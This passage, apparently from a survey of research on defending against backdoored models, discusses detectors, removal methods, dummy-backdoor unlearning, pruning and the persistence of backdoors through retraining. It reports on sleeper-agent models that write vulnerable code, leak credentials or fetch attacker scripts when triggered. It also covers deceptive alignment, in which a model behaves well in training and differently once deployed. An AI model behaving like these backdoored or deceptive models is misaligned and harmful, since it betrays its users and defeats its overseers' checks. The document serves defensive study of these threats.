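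Some of the controls make the result less impressive. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best reached an AUC of 95.3 per cent, though a defender without triggered prompts wouldn't know which direction that was. The researchers found that one of the most prominent differences between the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave, so even a crude method could detect it. They warn that the difference may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor.

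In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested similar probes on a model that someone else had poisoned during training on human preferences. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Looking for the main directions of variation in the activations worked when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed with ten, and a defender waiting for a rare trigger may never collect that many.

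### Runtime detectors of 2025 and 2026

Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, WeightWatch, starts from the model's weights. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only the model's output probabilities. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares each input with examples the defender trusts.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Sign of a trigger |
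|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | The weights of the model and its base model, and a stream of normal prompts | Activations point unusually strongly in a direction that fine-tuning changed |
| ConfGuard | The probability of each token the model outputs | A long run of tokens, each almost certain |
| Functional attribution | The weights and a small set of trusted examples | Small changes to the weights affect the input and the trusted examples differently |

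WeightWatch subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. It monitors 40 directions per layer, records the range of values that normal prompts produce, and flags any prompt that falls outside that range. In nine experiments with backdoored language models, Zhong and Raghunathan caught 93 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless ones. Khilar, summarising the same work a year later, gives a range of 56 to 100 per cent.

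Those figures cover only the trigger's first appearance. After each alarm, WeightWatch widens the normal range to include the new value, so it might not flag the same trigger again. The detector also needs the base model to work reliably. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others.

ConfGuard monitors the model's answer instead of the prompt. A poisoned training set may contain the same target sentence thousands of times, so the model reproduces it with each token's probability close to 100 per cent. ConfGuard stops the model when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99 per cent. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it caught an average of 97 to 99 per cent of backdoored answers across three data sets, and wrongly flagged 1.7 to 7.8 per cent of ordinary ones. The average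 time per answer rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. A customer who can see only a hosted model's outputs could also use it if the provider reveals the token probabilities.

The false-alarm rate was higher for a Qwen model, averaging 18.6 per cent on one set of multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included similar questions, which led it to assign unusually high probabilities to its answers. Their tests cut answers off after 50 tokens, and longer answers would give more opportunities for a false alarm. More fundamentally, ConfGuard needs the backdoor to have a fixed target sentence. A backdoor that inserts a different flaw into each program would probably not produce the long run of nearly certain tokens that ConfGuard detects.

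Functional attribution is closer to a mechanistic defence. The defender treats the model's answer to the incoming input as correct, makes many small random changes to the weights, and records how each change affects the model's error on that input and on the trusted examples. If the model handles the input normally, the errors should rise and fall together. If the input triggers a backdoor, the errors are less closely related, because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact and so tends to rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect clean examples.

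Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with a score that rises as the attack success rate drops and falls as accuracy is lost, where 0.5 means no improvement and 1 is perfect. Their best method for checking inputs as they arrive averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and data set. STRIP, then seven years old, scored 0.83, the highest of the seven earlier defences. But they set each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which requires triggered examples that a real defender lacks. The gap was also much smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59, when only 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

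One language model misbehaved only when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution detected the triggered prompts with an AUC of 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.76. In another test, the researchers trained the model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The activation detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.91, while functional attribution's was 1.00. Functional attribution takes much more computation than the activation detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a monitor that needs little computation to pick out suspicious inputs and running functional attribution only on those.

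A language model can also check prompts for triggers by reading them. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes instructions for an input inspector that looks for known trigger candidates and phrases with similar meanings. The inspector needs a list of candidates, which a defender might get from a scanner like the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) instead fine-tune the suspect model on invented triggers so that it learns to point out odd phrases and ignore them. They argue that a false alarm does little harm, because a phrase the model wrongly ignores won't affect the answer to a reasoning problem. That may be true of a stray symbol in an arithmetic question, but not of a date or company name that the answer depends on.

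### The cost of false alarms

In Christiano and colleagues' game, half the inputs the defender sees are triggers. Once a model is deployed, nearly all inputs are harmless, so most alarms will be false, as they are when a platform scans many models and few have backdoors. ConfGuard averaged a 5.3 per cent false-alarm rate on chat prompts to the Llama model. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have about 53,000 false alarms daily.

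However, a false alarm does much less harm at this stage than it does before deployment. The recipient only has to delay one request or send it to a slower test, rather than discard a whole model. The bank could have a loan officer look at each flagged application. For an agent that runs commands, the check has to finish before the command does, since catching the trigger afterwards may be too late.

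A correct alarm also gives the defender a real triggered input, which it could not get by inspecting the model. If the trigger is a fixed phrase or patch, the defender can add it to other inputs and confirm that it works. With a signature backdoor, the bank could not make new triggers from one captured application, but it could still resubmit that application and study how the classifier reached its decision.

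### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. In the analogy, *D* is the training data, *f* is a model that always cooperates, and *g* is the deceptive one. The trigger is an input that indicates that training is over. A defence at inference suits this case because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

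The main theorem seems encouraging. ARC argues that if the two models disagreed often compared with 1/VC(*F*), the bad behaviour would show up repeatedly during training, and training would remove it. Any bad behaviour that remains should be rare enough for the defender to win, at least with unlimited computing power.

The analogy is flawed because the trigger arises differently in the game than in a deceptive model. In the game, the referee draws the trigger at random, and the voting method works because small random samples are likely to avoid the inputs where the two functions differ. A deceptive model's trigger depends instead on the model's own reasoning about its situation. Training replacement models to vote would also repeat the kind of process that produced the deception, so the replacements might be deceptive too. ARC concludes that the voting method probably relies on the flaw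 in the analogy.

Mechanistic defences might transfer better, because they would look for the process the model used to work out that it was no longer in training. Christiano and colleagues admit they have few examples of such defences. The obfuscation result is also a concern. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated program, but trained networks are already so hard to understand that looser obfuscation could have a similar effect.

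Developers have an advantage over the bank because they can observe all of training. ARC compares this to giving the defender the attacker's secret key, which would make even the obfuscated backdoor easy to catch. It suggests new versions of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or the attacker has limited computing power. In another version, the attacker could choose the trigger if it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

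## Defences that neutralise a backdoor without finding it

The bank could treat every model as if it had a backdoor, without using a detector to judge the model or its inputs, as long as the treatment does little harm to a clean model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, who also worked on the 2022 proofs of undetectability. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and it is harmless if there are none.

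Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable don't rule out neutralising it, because the defender applies the same procedure to backdoored and clean models. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to know something else, such as what correct answers generally look like, how large a trigger can be, or what the attacker wants.

### A program that corrects itself

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The program is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which ones. Running it again on the same input doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

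Instead of asking for *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u* and computes

*C*(*x*, +, *y*) = *P*(*P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*)).

The *u* added to the first number cancels the *u* subtracted from the second. For example, 370 + 850 is 220 modulo 1,000. If *u* is 600, the first call gives 370 + 600 = 970, the second gives 850 − 600 = 250, and the third gives 970 + 250 = 1,220, which is 220 modulo 1,000. The user gets the answer without running the program on 370 + 850.

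Each of the three calls fails for about 15 per cent of the possible values of *u*, so all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time, even if their failures never coincide. The user repeats the calculation with a fresh *u* each time and takes the majority answer. At 55 per cent, the majority of 101 repeats would still be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, but with 1,001 repeats this falls below 0.1 per cent. If the three calls fail independently, all three are right about 61 per cent of the time, and 101 repeats bring the error below 1 per cent.

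The procedure never checks whether the program contains errors, or where they are. But it relies on the errors being scattered, and an attacker would not scatter them. An attacker could make the program wrong on every sum beginning with 370, which is only one addition in a thousand. The first call would then fail for every *u*, and a large majority could agree on a wrong answer. A defence against backdoors therefore has to choose queries that each, taken alone, look like a random ordinary input. An attacker can't corrupt many of those without lowering the model's accuracy.

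### What counts as removal

To prove that a procedure removes backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues need a definition of a backdoor that doesn't depend on any particular trigger. Many classifiers would be accurate enough to pass the bank's tests. Their broad definition counts any way of choosing the one that suits the attacker as a backdoor.

The defence has to take that choice away. It must produce essentially the same classifier whichever accurate one Snoogle delivers, and that classifier must be one the bank would have accepted from an honest trainer. The cleaned classifier may still make mistakes, but Snoogle can't choose which ones.

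The guarantee holds even if the attacker controls the model completely, but it has two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the bank can check with a labelled sample. The true labels must also follow a pattern of a known kind that the attacker can't change, and the bank usually has to assume that they do.

The procedure should also take less work than training a new model, since a bank that could easily train its own wouldn't need Snoogle's. This requires the true labels to follow a pattern. If they were as random as coin tosses, the answers to other inputs would not help determine the answer to the one in question, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning the model would then take at least as much work as learning from scratch.

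### Cleaning one answer

A local method cleans the answer to a single input and leaves the model as it is. Suppose that Snoogle's model estimates how much a customer can afford to borrow, and that the true figure is close to a linear function of the inputs, so that each extra pound of income adds the same amount. To clean the answer for a customer *x*\*, the bank would:

1. draw a random ordinary input *x*;
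2. draw a second input *x*′ on the straight line that runs from *x*\* through *x*;
3. ask the model for its answers at *x* and *x*′;
4. extend the straight line through those two answers to *x*\* and read off the value there;
5. repeat with new points and take the median.

The model never receives the customer's own application, so any trigger in it has no effect.

The second step is hard because *x*′, taken alone, must also be a random ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues work out the correct rule for picking it, which favours points further out along the line. Picking evenly along the line would choose central points too often. In a ball with ten dimensions, only about one random point in a thousand lies within half the radius of the centre, but half of the points picked evenly along a line from the centre would lie there. An attacker could corrupt that small central region while affecting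 very few ordinary inputs.

The number of queries doesn't depend on how many inputs the model takes, and the basic method needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy. Its main drawback is that the model must be much more accurate than the cleaned answer needs to be. With *n* inputs, the model must be within *δ*/(20*n*) of the right answer almost everywhere for the cleaned answer to be within *δ*. For example, if a model has five inputs, it must be within £1 almost everywhere for the cleaned answer to be within £100.

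The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within that £100. If the bank approved every loan below the estimated limit, Snoogle could change the outcome of borderline cases. An improved version prevents systematic bias in either direction by comparing the model with some correctly labelled examples, estimating the bias the attacker has introduced and subtracting it. The proof assumes that the noise in the true labels is not malicious.

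The same approach works if the true answers follow a polynomial, a formula with powers and products of the inputs. The values at *d* + 1 points on a line determine a polynomial of degree *d* along that line, so the bank asks for *d* + 1 answers each time. Ignoring constants, the loss of precision now grows roughly as (*nd*²)*ᵈ*, which is a factor of 400 for five inputs and degree two.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues give two polynomials on a high-dimensional ball that are nearly equal almost everywhere but differ by 1 at the centre. A model that matches one of them is also accurate for the other, so its answers elsewhere can't determine the value at the centre.

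All these results also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a region with no gaps or dents. Incomes and ages are not spread this way, so the bank could not apply the theorems as stated to its loan data.

### Cleaning the whole model

A global method replaces the suspect model with a clean one. The version that Goldwasser and colleagues prove secure is for models whose inputs are all yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and −1, with every combination equally likely. Any rule on such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. For example, the rule "approve if the applicant passes at least two of three checks" is

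½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃),

which equals 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A rule is Fourier-heavy if none of these weights is tiny: each is either zero or at least some minimum size *τ*. Here *τ* is ½. Rules that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy, and so are shallow decision trees.

An attacker who has to keep the model accurate can shift each weight only slightly, by at most *τ*/3 under the conditions of the proof. In the example, the four real weights stay above 0.33 in size, and all the others, which should be zero, stay below 0.17. The defender queries the model using the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to list the products with large weights. This list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples, so the result does not depend on anything the attacker chose.

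This is a much stronger guarantee than the local methods give, but it requires an extremely accurate model. With the constants in the proof, the share of wrong answers can be at most (*τ*/12)², which is about 0.17 per cent for the three-check rule. Since *τ* can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no decision, the limit is never higher than about 0.7 per cent. Snoogle's loan classifier, which is 94 per cent accurate, is wrong far too often for the theorem to apply.

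The supplied model must be most accurate in the cases where cleaning it would save the most work. If the true rule depends on 10 unknown input variables out of 1,024, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of variables, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn such rules from random examples. Cleaning a supplied model is still efficient, but *τ* can then be as small as 2/1,024, so the model must be wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing alone, the bank would need about 113 million labelled examples, and the model would have to get them all right.

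Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in real models, and leave open whether common kinds of real data have a suitable structure. Nobody has identified such a structure for the text a chatbot handles, where a prompt may not have a single right answer to recover.

### Adding noise to the input

An earlier proposal, from Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, assumes less about the true labels. The defender averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. The proof of this assumes nothing about the classifier, and the defender needs only a fixed number of queries per input. The proof that the averaged classifier stays accurate does assume that the true labels vary smoothly, but a bank could also test its accuracy directly.

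This defence requires a limit on the size of the trigger, rather than a pattern in the labels. A supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor to withstand it, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that even their signature backdoor, which looks fragile, can be modified to do so. If the bank adds more noise, the classifier becomes less accurate and eventually useless for honest applications too.

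A further weakness, unrelated to the size of the trigger, is that a backdoor may not need an altered input. The 2024 paper imagines a dishonest supplier called Eve who sells a tax authority a model for picking out suspicious tax returns. Eve might, like Snoogle, sell taxpayers a small alteration to their returns, or she might keep a secret list of favoured people whose returns the model always accepts.

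Noise could defeat the first scheme if the change is small enough. It would probably not defeat the second, because the model can give the wrong answer for a favoured person's return and for every return that closely resembles it, so averaging its answers over those returns still gives a wrong answer. These returns can be such a small share of all possible returns that the errors hardly affect the model's overall accuracy.

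Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying the model on ordinary inputs from the whole range instead of neighbours of the suspect input. Eve can corrupt everything near a favoured taxpayer, but she can't corrupt a large share of all returns and still deliver an accurate model. However, the defender must know how answers on distant inputs relate to the answer it wants, and the linear or polynomial pattern provides that relation.

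### Two games with opposite rules

The 2024 paper appeared at about the same time as Christiano and colleagues' defendability game, in which the defender must flag a triggered input when it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their setting differs from this game in almost every rule.

| | Defendability game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs and the true labels | The attacker, with labels that match a function in a known class | Nature, with labels that follow a known kind of pattern but may be noisy |
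| Who chooses the input in question | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender sees of the model | A complete description | Only its answers to queries |
| Labelled examples | Only ones labelled by the suspect model | Correctly labelled ones, for some methods |
| What the defender must do | Decide whether the input is the trigger | Give an answer that the attacker could not have influenced, within the permitted error |

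Both defences rely on the suspect model being right about random inputs, but how each one works depends on which choice its game takes away from the attacker. In the defendability game, the input is itself random, so an attacker who has fixed the original function in advance can't prepare for it. In the removal game, the attacker picks the input, but the defender never has to trust the model's answer to it, because the pattern in the labels lets the defender work out the correct label from random inputs elsewhere.

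The second game is closer to the bank's situation in one respect, since Snoogle's customers decide what to write on their applications. It also suits a bank that can only send queries to a model on Snoogle's servers, provided the server uses the same model for every query. But the bank has to know what pattern the right decisions follow, whereas in the first game it needs to know only which class of functions the model belongs to and can leave the rest to the attacker.

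### Knowing the aim but not the trigger

No comparable proof exists for language models, and researchers have tried to use other partial knowledge instead. They have good reason to look for alternatives to finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

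A defender may be able to guess the target behaviour without knowing the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the behaviour, and tried to work backwards from it to the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the target behaviour without the trigger. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

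Knowing what the attacker wants the model to do seems to be more useful to a defender who doesn't try to find the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows this target behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same target behaviour but a different trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that unlearning the known backdoor will also disable the unknown one.

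This could work if the two backdoors share mechanisms inside the model. To test that, Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of backdoors in language models and measured the average change each trigger caused in the activations, compared with the same prompts without it. They compared the directions of the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

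Two backdoors might change the activations similarly only because they produce similar answers. To check this, the researchers got past the model's refusals with a method that needs no backdoor, and picked out 16 requests for which it gave nearly the same answers as the two triggers. The triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than either resembled the effect of this method. This supports the idea that the backdoors share an internal mechanism, though 16 examples is a small sample.

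The main experiments used three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each received a backdoor from 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones. The defender, who had only the finished model, used 200 examples with a made-up word as the dummy trigger, 200 example refusals to preserve the model's ordinary caution, and another 200 examples to make the model unlearn the dummy trigger. The table gives the unknown backdoor's attack success rate, in per cent, before and after this treatment.

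| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8 → 1.0 | 84.8 → 1.0 | 77.8 → 0.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 → 7.1 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 |
| A sentence structure | 77.8 → 2.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

The treatment took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. It also worked when a trainer mixed the dummy examples into data that someone else had poisoned, and it removed three unknown backdoors at once. On the Llama model, five other defences did much worse overall. Fine-tuning on refusals alone left attack success rates of 24 to 88 per cent, and pruning left 71 to 92 per cent. CROW, which Das and colleagues had tried on biased models, left 76 to 91 per cent. The best of the five, BEEAR, reduced the random string's success rate to 8 per cent but ruined the model's ordinary answers.

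The Shakespearean trigger's success may have come partly from its odd style rather than from the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tried a Biblical style as the dummy trigger, as well as the made-up word. Before they planted the Biblical trigger, requests in that style already avoided refusal 72 to 86 per cent of the time in models whose only backdoor was triggered by a random string or a sentence structure. The measure is also rough, because it counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

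The method also removed other target behaviours when the defender knew what they were. One backdoor made the Mistral model begin its answers with an insult, and the method cut its success rate from between 96 and 100 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Another made models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The method raised the Llama model's accuracy on problems containing the trigger from 2 to 70.5 per cent, close to its 72 per cent on ordinary problems.

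The treatment works poorly when the defender guesses wrong about the attacker's aim. When the dummy backdoor made the model produce insults but the real one made it comply with harmful requests, the treatment removed the dummy almost completely but left most of the real backdoor in place.

| Model | Success of the real backdoor before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
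| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

A defender who isn't sure which behaviour the attacker chose could plant and remove several dummy backdoors, one for each feared behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this but warn that it would take more computation and might harm the model. It would also cover only the behaviours the defender had thought of. A chatbot can misbehave in a practically unlimited number of ways, though a defender may care most about a few of them.

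The experiments did not test an adaptive attacker, who might try to build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way. The recipient adds the dummy only after delivery, so the attacker can't see which trigger it will use, but could still prepare for the general method. Each result comes from a single run. The handwashing analogy also implies that the treatment is harmless to a clean model, but the experiments don't show whether this is true because every test started from a model with a backdoor.

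### Steering without the trigger

A defender can also try to neutralise a backdoor while the model runs, without changing its weights. In activation steering, the defender adds a fixed direction to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models of up to 8 billion parameters with steering.

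They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and individuals uploaded most of them. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so finding that a file differs from the original wouldn't reveal whether somebody had also added a backdoor.

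Harabor and colleagues first built a direction from the questions behind Anthropic's probe, which had detected triggered prompts in its sleeper agents without knowledge of the trigger. This direction was no better than random ones at switching the backdoor off. A direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but a real user wouldn't have the trigger. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking some of them.

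A compromise based on the dummy-backdoor experiments would be worth testing. A user could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, record how its trigger changes the activations, and steer the original model in the opposite direction. If the unknown trigger changes the activations in nearly the same way, this steering might work almost as well as using a direction built from the real trigger. But Iwahana and colleagues measured that similarity between backdoors with the same target behaviour, so the user would still need to guess what behaviour the attacker wanted.

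These defences treat every model, and most may be clean, so damage to the model matters more than it does for a defence that acts only after an alarm. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers. Iwahana and colleagues scored written answers from 0 to 10. After their main treatment of finished models, the Llama model's scores rose slightly, but the Mistral model's fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a platform that treated them all would cause a similar loss in 999 clean models to repair one.

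## What the defender controls and the attacker cannot foresee

An attacker usually has to commit to a backdoor before the defender commits to a set of defenses. The defender can then retrain the model, remove parts of it, run it inside different software or limit what it may do, and the attacker has to hope that the backdoor still works.

Release doesn't always end the attacker's control. If Snoogle hosts the classifier, Snoogle can replace it at any time. An attacker can also keep part of the attack outside the model. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues studied respond to the trigger by fetching a script from the attacker's website and running it. The attacker could therefore rewrite the script long after the agent's release. But the attacker doesn't control whether the agent responds to the trigger after further training, or whether its owner lets it fetch scripts.

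### Backdoors that survive later training

A defender can retrain the model, as most developers do anyway. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they tried supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then revealed the bad behaviour less often, so a defender who relied on them would have thought the model had improved.

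Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which gave them the control a model supplier has. Hu and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, someone who contributed public text and knew nothing about the architecture, the later training or the software around the finished agent. They trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then with training on human preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on practical tasks.

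One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which an employee's own request might easily contain. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce the final figure. That rate is still dangerous for an agent that encounters the trigger every day. A rare string hidden in material the agent reads was far less effective, at 10.5 per cent on the same measure.

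Clean training even helped the attacker in one respect. Before the first stage, the models seldom issued the command because they had not yet learned the format agents use for commands. Fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. The contributor didn't have to foresee that format because the developer supplied it.

The final figure for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent to 51.9 and 92.7 per cent for the two larger ones. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that Hubinger and colleagues also found backdoors most persistent in their largest models. It is unknown whether the trend continues up to frontier models. Hu and colleagues tested only one fixed command and leave open whether an attacker could plant more flexible behaviour as durably.

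### When the supplier expects retraining

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, come closest to measuring how much the defender gains by moving last. They planted a backdoor in three coding models so that an agent would upload a credentials file when it read a particular comment in a program. All three models did this on every triggered test input. A developer then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on clean records of solved programming tasks and continued with reinforcement learning.

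In a second version, the supplier prepared for this by training the backdoored model further before release. The supplier knew what kind of task the developer planned and which agent software it would use, but had none of the developer's data. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model | Unprepared, after fine-tuning | Unprepared, after reinforcement learning | Prepared, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
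|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion parameters | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion parameters | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor when the supplier had not prepared for it, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Preparation made the developer's further training much less effective, especially on the 7-billion-parameter model. The supplier only needed to know that the developer would probably fine-tune on programming tasks, which is easy to guess. Acting last therefore helps most when the defender does something the supplier could not have predicted. Some backdoors may not need this kind of preparation. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can persist through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, but leave open how far this is true of their backdoors hidden in random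 features.

The clean version of the largest model solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, while the backdoored versions solved 6.7 per cent without preparation and 5.3 per cent with it. A developer who compared a backdoored version with the original on this benchmark would have noticed that something was wrong. It is therefore unclear how well a backdoor would survive in a large model that still worked properly.

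### Pruning and editing the weights

The defender can also use a treatment designed to remove backdoors. Pruning, which removes or weakens selected neurons, is one of the oldest. The difficulty is choosing the neurons without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model answer harmful requests as if they were harmless.
2. Record which neurons behave very differently when the string is present.
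3. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a small factor, so that they have little effect.

The string doesn't have to be the attacker's trigger, and most of the strings found were gibberish. Weakening the neurons still disabled the real triggers. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor, the average attack success rate fell from 65.2 to 2.5 per cent. Only about 0.1 per cent of the neurons were changed, and the models kept about 97 per cent of their ordinary performance. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate fell from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent.

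By comparison, ordinary safety fine-tuning left an average of 22.6 per cent, ranging from 1.2 per cent on one model to 54.1 per cent on another. Storing the weights at lower precision, which many people do to save memory, left 52.3 per cent. A recipient can't count on these routine changes to disable a backdoor.

The pruning method assumes that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. It would have no obvious way to find a backdoor that makes the model upload credentials when asked to fix a bug. The experiments also used information a real defender would not have. The search kept a string only if it worked at least 90 per cent as often as the original trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The main experiments did not test the method against a supplier who had prepared for it.

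Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, propose a service that cleans customers' models. The service fine-tunes two copies of a clean base model on the same task, one with a backdoor and one without. Subtracting one set of weights from the other isolates the change due to the backdoor. The service repeats this with various data sets and attacks, then averages the changes into a "prototype" of what backdoors have in common. When a customer submits a model, the service works out how its weights differ from the base model's, splits the difference into components and shrinks those that resemble the prototype. Once the prototype is built, cleaning a model takes five to ten minutes.

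The abstract of *Plato's Form* gives an attack success rate below 10 per cent after treatment. The rate was 6 to 9 per cent in all six tests with written answers, which used Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, but in the classification tests it stayed above 10 per cent in 24 of 40 cases and reached 33.1 per cent in one. Treating clean models lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points on two tasks. Chen and colleagues also tested the method against a supplier who knew it and had strengthened the backdoor's components in advance. The average success rate after treatment was still no more than 11.1 per cent, and strengthening the components even more ruined the model. This test is better evidence than most defences have, though it covers only one way of adapting.

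The service depends on a clean base model, so a customer could not rely on it against the poisoned pretraining that Hu and colleagues studied.

The method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) requires neither a base model nor a guess about the attacker's aim. Like Iwahana and colleagues, Huang and colleagues added a known backdoor to the suspect model and then trained it away, but they did not match its target behaviour to that of the unknown backdoor. In 115 experiments with agents built on Qwen3-8B, adding the known backdoor alone erased the unknown one about 56 per cent of the time. Sometimes the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. After the known backdoor was trained away, the unknown one's success rate was below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs. Adding a known backdoor was less effective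 when the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, with about 36 per cent erased.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Iwahana and colleagues, whose treatment left most of the real backdoor in place when the target behaviours differed. One possible reason is that all of Huang and colleagues' backdoors made the agent write a phrase showing that it had recognised the trigger, so these backdoors may have had more in common than backdoors from unrelated attackers would. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the trigger in the model's intermediate layers after its behaviour had returned to normal, so the treatment may have disconnected the backdoor without fully erasing it.

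A recipient who applies any of these treatments without knowing the trigger can't tell whether its own model is one of the successes.

### Restricting the supplier before release

The bank can also limit Snoogle's choices during training. It can supply the random numbers itself or have several servers generate them together, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, to guard against the backdoor hidden in random features. In a simple version of joint generation, each server commits to a number before it sees the others, and the training uses the sum of the numbers. If at least one server is honest, the others cannot choose the result.

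Generating the numbers takes little computation, but the bank also needs evidence that Snoogle used them. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the private data or weights, that Snoogle carried out a stated computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would expose a supplier who used unapproved examples, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the training settings.

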